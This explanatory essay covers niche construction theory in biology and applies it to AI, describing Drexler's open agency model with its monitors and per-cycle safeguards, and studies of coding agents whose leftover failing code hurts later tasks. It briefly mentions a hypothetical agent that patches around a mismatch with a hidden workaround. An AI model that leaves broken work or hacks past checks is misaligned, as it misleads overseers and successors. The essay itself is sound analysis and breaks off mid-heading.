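# Niche construction and ecological inheritance as analogies for environments modified by AI

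## Niche construction and ecological inheritance in biology

In evolutionary biology, niche construction is the process by which organisms change the environment in which they, or other organisms, must survive and reproduce. Earthworms are an early and common example, and Charles Darwin devoted a book to their effect on soil in 1881. They drag organic matter into the soil, mix it with mineral material and leave casts on which microbes grow. A single worm changes very little, but many generations of worms change both the structure and the chemistry of the soil, so a worm that hatches today lives in ground that its ancestors partly made.

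In *Niche Construction*, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996) asked how worms' changes to the soil affect the worms' own evolution. They supposed that one gene influences how a worm works the soil, and that another influences a trait whose usefulness depends on the soil, such as how much mucus the worm secretes. After enough generations have worked the soil, a different mucus variant may leave the most offspring. A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that makes some heritable variants leave more descendants than others, so the worms in this example have altered a selection pressure on worms.

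In niche construction, organisms modify the selection pressures on themselves or on others. In ecological inheritance, those modified pressures pass to later generations through the environment, not through genes. "Niche" here means the sum of the selection pressures a population faces, not its place in an ecosystem, which is the everyday meaning in ecology. The recipient is the population or trait that faces the changed environment, and it need not be the constructor. A beaver's dam changes selection on many beaver traits, from social behavior to vulnerability to disease, and also changes conditions for the many other species around the pond.

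The worm story is a supposition, though, and biologists most often lack evidence for the evolutionary half of such stories. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, acknowledge that for many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that building them affected the evolution of the builder or any other species. They also list cases where researchers have shown such an effect, including in laboratory experiments with microbes.

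### Lewontin's equations

The Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin put the idea into mathematical form in 1983. He did it with two pairs of equations, which Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, set side by side. Lewontin's portrait of standard evolutionary theory is this:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

O stands for the organisms, E for their environment, and d/dt for the rate at which each changes over time. The function f describes how organisms evolve, depending on their current traits and their environment. For example, the climate warms or a river silts up, and the population adapts as best it can. The function g describes how the environment changes, and it depends only on E, so g and the starting conditions determine the environment's future regardless of what lives in it.

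Lewontin's alternative keeps the equation for the organisms and alters the one for the environment:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

Now the environment's rate of change depends on the organisms too, and neither equation has a solution without the other. Ecological inheritance is already present in this pair. Adding up all the changes since some starting time gives

E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ g(O(s), E(s)) ds,

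so that today's environment is the original one plus every later contribution, including the contributions of organisms long dead.

Lewontin left f and g general, but a simple example makes the behavior easier to see. Let O be the number of worms, E the depth of worked soil, and g(O, E) = aO − bE. Each worm adds a depth a per year, and erosion removes soil at a rate bE. With a steady number of worms, the soil settles at a depth of aO/b. If the worms then vanish, the depth halves every 0.69/b years, which is about 1.4 years for b = 0.5 and about 690 years for b = 0.001. In the slower case, any worms that recolonize the site during those centuries start out in soil that earlier worms made.

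Fromhage and Houston object that dE/dt = g(E) misdescribes what biologists believed, since Darwin's book on worms alone shows they knew that organisms alter their own selective environment. This objection is part of a longer dispute over how much niche construction theory adds to ordinary evolutionary biology. The equations are useful either way because they state the two conditions for feedback. Organisms must affect how the environment changes (O must appear in g), and the environment must affect how organisms change (E must appear in f).

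Lewontin supplied the argument, but the term "niche construction" came later. According to Laland and colleagues, the Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee coined it in 1988, introduced the concept of ecological inheritance, and was the first to argue that niche construction should be recognized as an evolutionary process in its own right. His 1996 paper with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman brought these ideas to prominence among evolutionary biologists and ecologists. Population-genetic models followed, and in 2003 the three published the monograph that gave the field its standard definitions.

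### Three tests, and the case of milk

Everything alive changes its surroundings to some degree, so the definition needs a way of sorting the cases that matter. Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Under niche construction*, proposed criteria for this, which Laland and colleagues condense to three:

1. An organism must significantly modify environmental conditions.
2. The modification must influence selection pressures on a recipient organism.
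3. At least one recipient population must respond by evolving, and the modification must be the cause.

A case counts as niche construction if it meets the tests of modification and changed selection. The further test of evolutionary response is whether evolution has occurred as a result. Laland and colleagues acknowledge that the word "significantly" leaves room for judgment, because researchers must decide whether a change is large and lasting enough that it could plausibly affect selection.

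The best-studied human case is dairy farming. The small intestine can absorb lactose, the sugar in milk, only after an enzyme called lactase splits it. Young mammals produce lactase, but production normally falls after weaning, so most adult humans digest lactose poorly. Some people keep producing the enzyme throughout life, a heritable trait called lactase persistence. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* (Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues, 2014) explains that a change to a single DNA letter accounts for most lactase persistence in Europe.

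Dairying passes the test of modification easily. It put animal milk into the diet of adults, where wild mammals rarely find any.

Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) reason in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that lactase persistence is unlikely to have helped anyone who had no supply of fresh milk. Once herds provided one, adults with persistence could drink freely what others could use only in part. The advantage was probably never all-or-nothing. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* points out that adults without persistence can drink modest amounts of milk without trouble and can consume more as yogurt and cheese, which contain less lactose. The strength of selection therefore depended on what people did with their milk as well as on whether they kept cows.

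Most cases of niche construction lack enough evidence of an evolutionary response, but the evidence for lactase persistence is unusually good. In living populations, the persistence variant is common where people have a long history of dairying. That correlation alone does not show that dairying came first, because it would also appear if tolerant peoples had been the ones to take up dairying, an explanation biologists long favored. Ancient DNA provides evidence against that explanation. Itan and colleagues note that the European variant was very rare or absent among early Neolithic central Europeans, while Krüttli and colleagues found it at high frequency in the medieval population of the same region. A review of the ancient samples, *Discoveries and advances in plant and animal genomics*, dates the rise to between 3000 BC and 1200 AD. The DNA surrounding the variant has also stayed largely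 intact, a sign that the variant is young and spread fast under strong selection.

At least five human populations evolved lactase persistence independently, so coincidence is a poor explanation. But Central Asian herders consume a great deal of dairy and mostly lack the trait, according to *Precision nutrition across climates*. Fermentation may have removed enough lactose to weaken the selection pressure, or the right mutation may never have appeared or spread. The herders' case alone cannot settle which explanation is right, but it shows that a population can pass the test of modification, with a large and lasting change to its diet, and still not show the expected evolutionary response.

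### By-products and learned behavior

People learned dairy farming from one another rather than inheriting it genetically, and the practice changed selection on a gene for digestion. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), a joint paper by one leading advocate of the theory and four skeptics, treats this as a flagship example. The skeptics dispute what it means for evolutionary theory, but not that dairying came before the genetic change.

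Learned behavior counts as niche construction, and not only in humans. British tits learned to peck through the foil tops of milk bottles. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman suggested that the new food might select for different digestive enzymes or for better learning, but noted that nobody knew whether it had. A human example is better supported. Laland and colleagues report that, in many populations, farming and eating starchy foods selected for extra copies of a gene for salivary amylase, which digests starch.

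Niche construction also includes by-products, which are effects that selection never favored for their own sake. Snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside rocks, and in doing so produce soil that helps to support a whole desert ecosystem. Seabird droppings turn island shrub into lush grassland. Benefits to the snails and birds do not explain why these effects exist, but the surroundings of many other species depend on them. Niche construction is therefore broader than the extended phenotype, Richard Dawkins's term for an effect of genes outside the body that is itself an adaptation, such as the beaver's dam.

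Odling-Smee, Erwin and colleagues (2013) observe in *Niche Construction Theory* that a human building such as a house is not a biological adaptation, but that calling it a by-product would ignore that somebody designed it. They propose that selection produced a general ability to learn and share knowledge, and that people use this ability to make purposeful structures that selection never acted on individually.

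The definition of niche construction is so broad that almost anything qualifies at first glance. Scott-Phillips and colleagues mention the layer of warm, moist air around a warm-blooded animal and the chemical traces of a decomposing body. The theory's founders chose the broad definition deliberately, because small effects can turn out to matter. Separating consequential cases from trivial ones therefore depends almost entirely on testing whether selection changed and whether an evolutionary response followed.

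### A legacy that nothing copies

In genetic inheritance, parents pass copies of their DNA only to their offspring. Ecological inheritance occurs when changes that organisms make to their environment persist. A beaver dam, for example, remains after its builders die, and the next beavers to live there face the selection pressures that come with a pond, whether or not they are the builders' descendants.

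Niche construction does not always produce ecological inheritance, and Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman use three animals to distinguish the cases. Many spiders build webs because each spider inherits genes for web-building. The constant presence of webs may have selected for further traits, such as the dummy spiders that some species put in their webs to distract birds. But no web passes from parent to offspring, so this is niche construction without ecological inheritance. A cuckoo chooses another species' nest for its egg, and so passes on a particular environment to its own chick. With earthworms, many ancestors contribute to the soil that many descendants inherit, so it is pointless to trace the effect to any one parent.

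Since nothing copies the legacy, it can decay. Odling-Smee and colleagues point out that a change to the environment has no evolutionary effect if it dissipates too quickly or if other processes swamp it. How long such changes last varies widely. Bog moss forms peat that can persist for hundreds or thousands of years after the moss dies. Without continued repair, nests and dams tend to fall apart or attract other animals that dismantle them. These differences correspond to different values of b in the toy equation above.

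An ecological inheritance can also alter selection on organisms unrelated to those that left it, including members of other species. In their glossary, Odling-Smee and colleagues count a change in the local mix of species as part of the inheritance. The inheritance can also harm the constructor's own descendants. A lineage that has greatly changed an environment can leave no descendants to live in it, and a lineage that did nothing to change it can move in.

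Unlike genes, soil carries no information about how to build an organism. Odling-Smee and colleagues make one exception to this contrast between genes and the inherited environment, for certain artifacts, such as books and computers, which hold know-how as well as matter. A descendant that finds such an artifact inherits instructions as well as environmental conditions, provided it can read them.

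### Selecting among variants, or shaping each one

So far, the changed environment has affected which variants leave more descendants. An environment can also change how an individual develops, without selection. The philosopher Karola Stotz (2017) bases an argument on this difference in *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*. She defines the selective niche by the environmental factors that affect which organisms survive and reproduce better than others, and the developmental niche by the factors that affect how an organism's life cycle unfolds.

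Her example is the water flea. When predatory fly larvae are around, young water fleas grow a spiked helmet, which makes them harder to eat. A chemical that the larvae release triggers this growth, but the larvae themselves kill unprotected fleas. So the chemical belongs to the flea's developmental niche and the predator to its selective niche, although the two nearly always occur together. The developmental influence can also occur without the selective pressure. The offspring of fleas that met the predator sometimes grow helmets where no predator lives, and the helmets then give them no advantage.

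The distinction between selective and developmental niches matters when interpreting evidence. In a population of genetically identical individuals, a changed selective niche produces no genetic evolution because there are no heritable differences to select among. A changed developmental niche can still make the next generation look and behave quite differently, and someone who compared only the two generations might mistake this for evolution. For example, Odling-Smee and colleagues note that piles of stone tools left by macaques influence how young monkeys learn to use tools. A tradition can continue this way with no change in any gene.

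### From organisms to AI systems

Applying these ideas to artificial intelligence requires a few more terms. A model is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts to fit data or earn rewards. Deployment is the release of a model into actual use. An agent is a model, together with the software around it, that takes actions such as editing files or sending messages. A planning cycle is one round in which an AI system observes the world, proposes plans, has one chosen and carries it out. A successor is a later model or agent that replaces or follows an earlier one. When an agent edits a shared file, the next planning cycle, another agent or a successor may start from the edited version. Whether this resembles worms living in soil that earlier worms have worked depends on whether such changes are large and lasting, whether they affect which AI systems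 people keep and build on, and whether later systems differ as a result. The changed environment may instead influence only what each system does, without any selection among systems.

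## How a modified environment changes evolution, and what biologists dispute

Earthworms work the soil and beavers flood valleys, but such examples don't show how strongly a modified environment affects evolution, for how long, or whether it can produce evolutionary outcomes that would not otherwise have occurred. Biologists use mathematical models to address these questions. *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996) introduced the model that most of the later work builds on. *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1999) added natural renewal and decay to it.

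### The two-locus model

The model follows two loci, or positions on a chromosome, which can be treated here as two genes. The constructing gene affects how much of some resource builds up in the environment, and the level of that resource determines which variant of the recipient gene does better. In the earthworm example, the constructing gene is the one for working the soil and the recipient gene is the one for mucus.

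The constructing gene has variants E and e, and the recipient gene has variants A and a. (E no longer stands for Lewontin's environment.) Each individual carries two copies of each gene, so it is EE, Ee or ee for the first and AA, Aa or aa for the second. The symbol p stands for the share of all copies of the constructing gene that are E.

In the 1996 version, the resource level R depends only on how common E has been over the past n generations. The simplest case is a plain average, but recent or distant generations can also count for more. In the 1999 version, nature can also renew or deplete the resource:

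Rₜ = λ₁Rₜ₋₁(1 − γpₜ) + λ₂pₜ + λ₃

- Rₜ is the resource level in generation t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Rₜ₋₁ is the level one generation earlier.
- λ₁ is the share of last generation's resource that survives natural depletion. At λ₁ = 1 nothing decays by itself.
- λ₂ sets how much the carriers of E add. Biologists call this positive niche construction.
- γ sets how much the carriers of E use up or destroy, which is negative niche construction.
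- λ₃ is what nature adds whether or not anyone constructs.

The sum of λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ cannot exceed 1, which keeps R within its range. The model is simplified so that constructors either add to the resource or deplete it, but not both.

If p stays constant and constructors only add to the resource, its level settles at (λ₂p + λ₃)/(1 − λ₁). With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.1, the level settles at 0.5 if there are no constructors and at 1 if every individual carries E. Constructors add only 0.1 per generation but double the resource, because four-fifths of each contribution carries over into the next generation. This helps to explain one of the main conclusions of the 1999 paper, that construction can alter evolution substantially even when it affects the resource only weakly.

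An individual's fitness, meaning its expected success in leaving descendants, has two parts:

fitness = (effect of constructing gene × effect of recipient gene) + ε × (resource term)

The first pair of brackets covers selection from everything except the resource. The effect of the constructing gene is α₁ for EE, 1 for Ee and β₁ for ee, and the effect of the recipient gene is α₂ for AA, 1 for Aa and β₂ for aa. The resource term is R for AA, √(R(1 − R)) for Aa and 1 − R for aa. The number ε, which lies between −1 and 1, sets the strength and direction of the resource's effect.

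At R = 0.5 all three resource terms equal 0.5, so the resource favors neither allele. If ε is positive, R above 0.5 favors A and R below 0.5 favors a. A negative ε reverses this. The model meets both conditions for feedback from Lewontin's equations, since p appears in the equation for the resource and R appears in the fitness of the recipient gene.

The form of the resource term has an odd consequence. A rare variant occurs almost entirely in individuals with one copy, so a rare A spreads only if Aa does better than aa. When the resource is at its maximum (R = 1), the resource term is zero for both, so A gains almost nothing from it. In *Niche construction in evolutionary theory*, a critique in the *Journal of Genetics*, Gupta, Prasad, Dey and colleagues (2017) point out that stronger construction can therefore slow the spread of A. This result comes from the square root that the modelers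 chose for Aa, and there is no particular reason to expect it in real soil or ponds.

### Selection that arrives late and outlasts its cause

The resource takes time to build up and run down, so selection on the recipient gene can lag behind changes in the constructing gene. For example, suppose that R in the 1996 version is the simple average of p over the last ten generations, and that a population with no constructors switches to constructing all at once. After four generations R is 0.4, and selection still favors a. Selection favors A from the sixth generation onward.

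Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, use two terms for such lags. Evolutionary inertia means that a population shows no noticeable response for a number of generations after selection begins. They also use the term for populations that need a long time, or unusually strong selection, to leave a stable state. Evolutionary momentum means that a population keeps changing in the original direction after selection on the constructing gene has stopped or reversed.

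A made-up example shows how selection can continue after its cause has stopped. Suppose the resource stands at 0.8 when construction stops. Natural processes add nothing (λ₃ = 0), and 90% of the resource survives each generation (λ₁ = 0.9), so the equation simplifies to Rₜ = 0.9Rₜ₋₁. Let ε be 0.3, and assume no other selection acts on the recipient gene.

| Generations after construction stops | Resource level R | Fitness of AA compared with aa |
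|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 17.0% higher |
| 1 | 0.720 | 12.2% higher |
| 2 | 0.648 | 8.0% higher |
| 3 | 0.583 | 4.4% higher |
| 4 | 0.525 | 1.3% higher |
| 5 | 0.472 | 1.4% lower |

Selection favors A for four generations after construction stops and then disfavors it. If A made up 20% of copies when construction stopped, it would reach only about 22% by the fourth generation and then begin to fall. If 99% of the resource survived each generation, A would keep its advantage for 46 generations instead of four. Natural renewal can prevent the reversal. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₃ = 0.06, the resource never falls below 0.6, and selection keeps favoring A indefinitely.

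Gupta and colleagues report that the 1999 version, as first set up, shows neither inertia nor momentum, although a suitably small λ₂ restores both. The example above does show momentum because construction stops abruptly. Normally, a gene variant declines over many generations, and a resource that decays at a moderate rate declines with it, with little or no lag. Momentum should therefore matter most where construction can start or stop much faster than the resource can respond.

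### Harmful variants that spread, and balances that come and go

Lags change the timing of evolution, but niche construction can also change its outcome. According to the 1996 paper, niche construction can cause an otherwise harmful variant to reach fixation, meaning that every copy of the gene in the population is that variant. It can also keep two variants in the population where one would normally replace the other, or remove one of two variants that would normally coexist.

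*Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) gives an example in which AA has a basic fitness of 1.1, Aa 1 and aa 0.9. With no resource effect, A should replace a. When the resource is scarce (R = 0.1) and ε = 0.3, the resource terms add 0.03, 0.09 and 0.27, giving totals of 1.13 for AA, 1.09 for Aa and 1.17 for aa. If A is rare, nearly all its copies are in Aa individuals, which have the lowest fitness, so selection removes it. The variant a then takes over even though all other sources of selection oppose it.

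The outcome also depends on the starting frequencies. If A already makes up more than two-thirds of the copies, most A copies are in AA individuals, and A replaces a instead. Two populations in identical surroundings could therefore end up with different genes because their histories differed. The word "harmful" can mislead here, because a is the worse variant only if one leaves out the resource, and every individual in the model lives with it.

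With ε = −0.3 and a plentiful resource (R = 0.9), the same basic fitnesses give totals of 0.83 for AA, 0.91 for Aa and 0.87 for aa. Individuals with one copy of each variant now do best, so selection keeps both, with A at about a third of the copies. Construction can also destroy such a balance. Without construction, basic fitnesses of 0.95 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0.9 for aa keep both variants in the population. With R = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the totals become 1.22 for AA and 1.09 for Aa, and A takes over.

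In all these cases the whole population shares one resource level, so an individual that does not construct benefits as much as one that does. It is therefore unclear why a constructing variant would spread if construction lowers the constructor's fitness. Silver and Di Paolo (2006), in *Spatial effects favour the evolution of niche construction*, added space to the model, so that constructors change mainly their own neighborhood. Across a broad range of conditions, constructing variants drove themselves to fixation. They created local conditions that favored A, and because they tended to occur in the same individuals as A, they spread along with it.

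*Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients* (Han and Hui, 2014) also includes a spatial version of the model, a grid of 200 by 200 cells in which natural renewal of the resource rises steadily from one edge to the other. Despite this smooth gradient, the simulated population's genetic makeup changed abruptly at intermediate resource levels. Some of this sorting appeared even without niche construction. Stronger construction moved the boundaries toward the poorer end, as expected if constructors can raise a poor site above the switching point.

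### When the constructing trait is learned

The constructing trait need not be genetic. In their 2001 paper, Laland and colleagues replaced the constructing gene with a practice that children learn from their parents. They argue that earlier models of genes and culture were incomplete because those models tied selection directly to how common a practice was.

Their example is yam farming in West Africa. Farmers cut clearings in the rainforest, and the clearings collected standing water where malaria-carrying mosquitoes bred. Malaria strengthened selection for the sickle-cell variant, one copy of which protects against the disease. But the amount of water depends on rainfall as well as farming, so a plot of yam farming against the frequency of the variant might show no clear relationship. The model therefore has to include the water as a variable, with λ₃ representing the effect of rain and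 λ₂ the effect of clearing.

If children take up practices in proportion to their parents' habits, the cultural model mostly behaves like the genetic one. The results differ when children of mixed couples lean toward one practice. A practice can then die out even if it helps those who follow it. In one example, this happens when practitioners have a fitness of 1.1 against 0.9 for everyone else, but only a quarter of the children of mixed couples take up the practice. The bias in children's choices can greatly increase or reduce the genetic effects of niche construction, depending on its direction. Time lags are usually shorter than in the genetic model because practices spread faster than genes.

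These results are all theoretical. Laland and Sterelny grant that the two-locus models are specialized, but add that other mathematical approaches, such as models of how mothers affect their offspring, give consistent answers. A later paper, *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, uses the same basic arrangement for traits that vary by degree, with one trait creating a resource that affects another trait. In this model, however, the resource changes how the second trait develops, so the resource is part of what Stotz calls the developmental niche.

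Real cases that resemble the model are harder to identify. Laland and Sterelny suggest aphids, whose feeding causes plants to make more cysteine, a nutrient aphids cannot make. Bacteria that live inside aphids had a gene for making it. Once the plants supplied enough cysteine, selection apparently stopped protecting that gene, and mutations disabled it. Here the constructor (the aphid) and the recipient (the bacterium) are different species.

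### The extended phenotype

Many biologists accept all of this but see no need for a new theory. Richard Dawkins, one of the sharpest critics, argues in his account of the extended phenotype that a beaver's dam evolved the same way its teeth did, because gene variants that led to better dams left more copies of themselves.

In terms of the two-locus model, this is selection on the constructing gene, through α₁ and β₁. Niche construction theory adds the recipient gene, which here stands for beaver traits that the pond affects but that are unrelated to building. It also covers by-products, such as the desert snails' soil, and much learned behavior. Each Galápagos woodpecker finch learns for itself to pry insects from bark with cactus spines. No gene specifies the habit, yet Laland and Sterelny think it probably created selection for a bill suited to holding tools, rather than for the long tongue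 and sharp bill of a true woodpecker.

In 2004, Dawkins objected to the idea of "cyclical causation" between organism and environment. He argued that causation runs one way, because a mutation can alter a body but an experimenter who alters a body does not thereby alter its genes. Laland and Sterelny reply that this is true of bodies but not of environments. If a population keeps changing its surroundings in the same way, and the new surroundings keep favoring one variant over another, the environmental change precedes and causes genetic change. The two claims are compatible. Building a dam does not change a beaver's DNA, but the resulting pond can change which beavers' DNA becomes common. The two-locus model requires only the second effect.

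Dawkins nevertheless wanted biologists to abandon the term "niche construction" "forthwith", as Scott-Phillips and colleagues report in a 2014 paper. Their paper is the best guide to what biologists actually dispute, though Kevin Laland is the only co-author who advocates niche construction theory.

### A process, or a cause of selection?

The skeptics define evolution as change in how common different gene variants are from one generation to the next. Four processes cause it: natural selection, genetic drift (change by chance), mutation, and migration. Niche construction changes a population's genes only through these four. The skeptics therefore consider it a category error to add niche construction to the list, because it is a cause of selection rather than a process like selection. A change in climate can also cause selection, but biologists don't list climate as an evolutionary process.

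Laland defines an evolutionary process more broadly, as anything that systematically biases the direction or rate of evolution. He also rejects the comparison with climate. Genes or learning guide how organisms change their surroundings, so organisms often create conditions that would not otherwise arise. A constructed resource also increases or decreases with the number of constructors, sometimes over many generations, while the weather does not depend on how any population is evolving.

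The 1999 equation is compatible with both positions. A resource level of 0.8 selects for A equally strongly whether rain or constructors supplied the resource, as the skeptics argue. The amount that constructors supply changes as their population evolves, while λ₃ stays the same, as Laland argues. Neither side would have to change a term, so this part of the dispute seems to be more about the meaning of "process" than about any fact about organisms.

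Laland and Sterelny also argue against treating niche construction as a mere background condition, as one might treat population size. Whether something is background depends on the question. A biologist studying how rabbits become resistant to a virus can take it for granted that rabbits breed in warrens, but one studying how rabbits and hares came to differ cannot, since hares do not breed in warrens. This is a good reason to include construction in some models, but weaker support for putting it in the same category as selection. The joint paper describes the skeptics' narrower definition as probably the majority view among evolutionary biologists.

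### Does construction make environments fit their occupants?

The question of what produces the fit between organisms and their surroundings has more substance. Natural selection tends to improve this fit because it favors variants that help their carriers. Advocates hold that niche construction is another source of fit, since organisms change their surroundings to suit themselves. Termites, for example, regulate the temperature and humidity of their mounds, so part of their fit with their surroundings comes from changes they made.

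The skeptics see no reason for construction to improve organisms' fit to their environment in general. Parasites that compete within one host, for example, may extract resources so fast that they kill it sooner, which lowers the host's fitness. Laland accepts that construction can do harm, and that a habit that helps now may hurt descendants as its effects build up. But he argues that construction must help the constructor on average in the short term, because organisms that changed their surroundings at random could not stay alive, and selection or learning would weed out habits that did more harm than good. *Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler, 2017) later argued that construction alters selection in an orderly, directed and sustained way.

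Laland's argument is plausible for nests and burrows, which the builder uses itself, but much weaker for effects on other species. As the skeptics point out, harming a tree does not in itself cause selection against a beaver's habits. Change can also be "orderly" without being beneficial, since a population could change its surroundings in the same direction for a thousand generations and leave them worse for its descendants. The two-locus model does not support a general tendency either way, because ε can be positive or negative and constructors can add to the resource or deplete it. Both sides of the joint paper agree that the question is at least potentially empirical, though they differ on how easily anyone could measure the answer. Laland also concedes that niche construction theory makes no general formal prediction about how well organisms will fit their environments, although he thinks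 it might one day.

### Is the idea too broad, and is it new?

The skeptics think the broad definition of niche construction is hard to reconcile with the claim, also made in the literature, that evolutionary biologists have neglected it. If niche construction includes everything organisms do, biologists have studied it for more than a century. For example, females' choice of mates drives selection on males' ornaments, and predators and prey change selection on each other. According to the review *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, organisms in such cases both undergo selection and create the conditions for it.

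E. D. Brodie made a related complaint in a review of the advocates' 2003 monograph, which *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* quotes at length. He called it a "straw man" to suggest that biologists think living things do not influence selection. He traced the basic idea back at least to R. A. Fisher, a founder of mathematical genetics, whose work allowed for the way growing populations degrade their environments.

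Laland defends the broad definition on pragmatic grounds. In his view, whether discarded shells or hoof prints count as niche construction depends on whether they provide resources for other organisms or build up enough to affect selection on later generations. He acknowledges that biologists had studied such effects, but says they did so piecemeal and paid too little attention to long-lasting environmental legacies. The skeptics find this modest position hard to reconcile with statements elsewhere that evolutionary theory needs an "overhaul". They have a point about the rhetoric, but the three tests can still make such a broad definition workable.

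In their 2017 critique, Gupta and colleagues wrote out the equations of the 1996, 1999 and 2001 papers and concluded that these papers' models add nothing substantial to what standard two-gene models had already shown. The standard models already allowed for frequency dependence, in which a variant's success depends on how common some variant is, and for epistasis, in which one gene's effect depends on another. Gupta and colleagues also found that the 1996 and 1999 papers use "positive" niche construction differently, which can confuse readers. In the 1996 paper it means that more resource helps A (ε > 0), while in the 1999 paper it means that constructors add to the resource (λ₂ > 0), whichever variant the resource helps.

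The critics are right that the mathematics is frequency dependence with an extra step, because the fitness of A depends on R, and R depends on the frequency of E. The extra step matters because a resource can store the effects of past generations, which causes the lags. The critics include those lags in their own account of the 1996 model, but they deny that inertia and momentum require a new theory of evolution.

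The advocates Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland (2017) replied in the same journal with *Why Gupta et al.'s critique of niche construction theory is off target*, calling the critique superficial and saying that it attacked claims the theory does not make. They denied, for instance, that the theory makes strong claims on the basis of its formal models, and they defended treating construction as a process, arguing that this has been productive. The denial seems inconsistent with the 1999 paper, which states that its analysis "confirms that niche construction can be a potent evolutionary agent". The argument from productivity is harder to judge. A new vocabulary can draw researchers to neglected questions, and the skeptics accept that it may have done so for beaver dams. They add that any new approach could do the same by picking an unstudied topic and building a model of it.

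### What both sides accept

Both sides accept that organisms alter the environments that select them, that this can have important evolutionary consequences, as dairy farming did, and that biologists studied such effects before the term "niche construction" existed. They also agree that the altered environment can harm the organisms that made it, and that standard evolutionary theory could, in principle, make every prediction that niche construction theory makes.

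An analogy between AI systems and niche-constructing organisms can safely borrow the sequence in which a population changes its environment, the change persists, and the changed environment alters which variants do better. The analogy should not assume that constructors tend to make their surroundings suit them, or that construction drives evolution on a par with selection, because biologists have not settled either point.

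## Later planning cycles in a world that earlier cycles changed

An AI system can change the conditions of its own later work without being retrained. In the simplest case, the parameters the model learned in training stay fixed and only the world changes between planning cycles. The open agency model is a useful test case because it divides planning among several components, none of which needs to hold a long-term plan.

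### One cycle of an open agency

The open agency model comes from Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. He contrasts it with an older picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent has its own goals, forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out. An open agency splits this work into roles. People supply the goal as a prompt. Generative models propose many varied plans, most of which are never carried out. Independent critics compare the proposals and help people choose one. Task agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors check the results and guide revisions. One capable model could fill all of these roles. The researcher davidad used the same name for his own proposal in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, but no longer uses it as a proper name.

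Suppose a water utility uses an open agency to collect pressure readings from its pumping stations every week. On Monday a manager enters the request. One model proposes sending technicians to the stations, and another proposes installing remote sensors. Critics estimate each plan's cost and look for flaws. The manager picks a plan, and task agents book vans or order parts. On Friday the monitors check the readings and the cycle ends. The following Monday, the planners have the same parameters and no memory of the week before.

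Drexler expects this arrangement to be safer than a single agent. A system that receives its goals as prompts has less reason to resist changes to them, people can read the plans, and each task has limits on time and money. But these safeguards apply to one cycle at a time, and changes such as installed sensors remain after the cycle ends.

### How an earlier action enters the next cycle

The sensors can change the options, costs, and evidence in later planning. Planners can propose hourly readings that would have been impractical before, and weekly readings become cheaper. The sensors record only pressure, whereas technicians might have noticed damp ground beside a station. Even critics who are independent of the planners judge the next plan from a record that an earlier plan shaped.

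The best measurements come from software, because researchers can copy a code repository exactly and vary only its history. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice, with the same agent, instructions and hidden tests. One run started from the code the project's developers had written for the earlier tasks, and the other from the code the agent had left. Each task ran in a fresh session, so only the repository carried over. This is close to a planning cycle, although one system does both the planning and the work.

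In all ten combinations of coding system and model tested, agents solved fewer later tasks when they started from their own code, by an average of 5.6 percentage points. This is unlikely to be chance, because on the opening task, where both runs began from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction. The average gap grew from 4.0 points on the middle task to 7.2 on the last. When success also required every earlier task's tests to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

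Most of this loss came from unfixed earlier failures. About two-thirds of the repositories that agents inherited from themselves already failed tests from earlier tasks, and agents got all the tests passing in only 1.9% of those cases. Where the inherited code passed the earlier tests, agents did as well starting from their own code as from the developers' (56.6% against 54.3%, within the margin of error). In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task, so some of the measured loss reflects unfinished work rather than a modified environment.

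An inherited change can also help. Where the earlier tests passed, Pan and colleagues measured how much the agent's previous changes overlapped with the functions it had to edit for the next task. An increase of one standard deviation in overlap was associated with 14% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes and that largely determine its cost. The result came from an exploratory search through 24 associations, four of which were statistically distinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce about one, but three of the four involved this overlap, so the result probably isn't due to chance.

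Costs may rise over longer sequences. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents extended their own programs through three to eight stages, and again only the files persisted. The average cost per stage rose 2.2 times from start to finish. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. But the requirements also grew, and the researchers ran no comparison from clean code, so the effect of inherited code can't be separated from that of harder tasks. When Pan and colleagues' agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code. Three small tasks may be too few for higher costs to appear.

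There is less evidence about how earlier actions mislead later planners. In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that adds an odd rounding step to get past a mismatch between two parts of a program. Months later, another agent with no memory of the mismatch mistakes the rounding for a requirement and builds around it. This example is hypothetical, but Pan and colleagues describe a somewhat similar real case. An agent's faulty change failed its tests, and in the next task the agent reused the faulty logic and failed again. When it started that task from the developers' code instead, it succeeded.

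### A job that costs 10, 32 or 2

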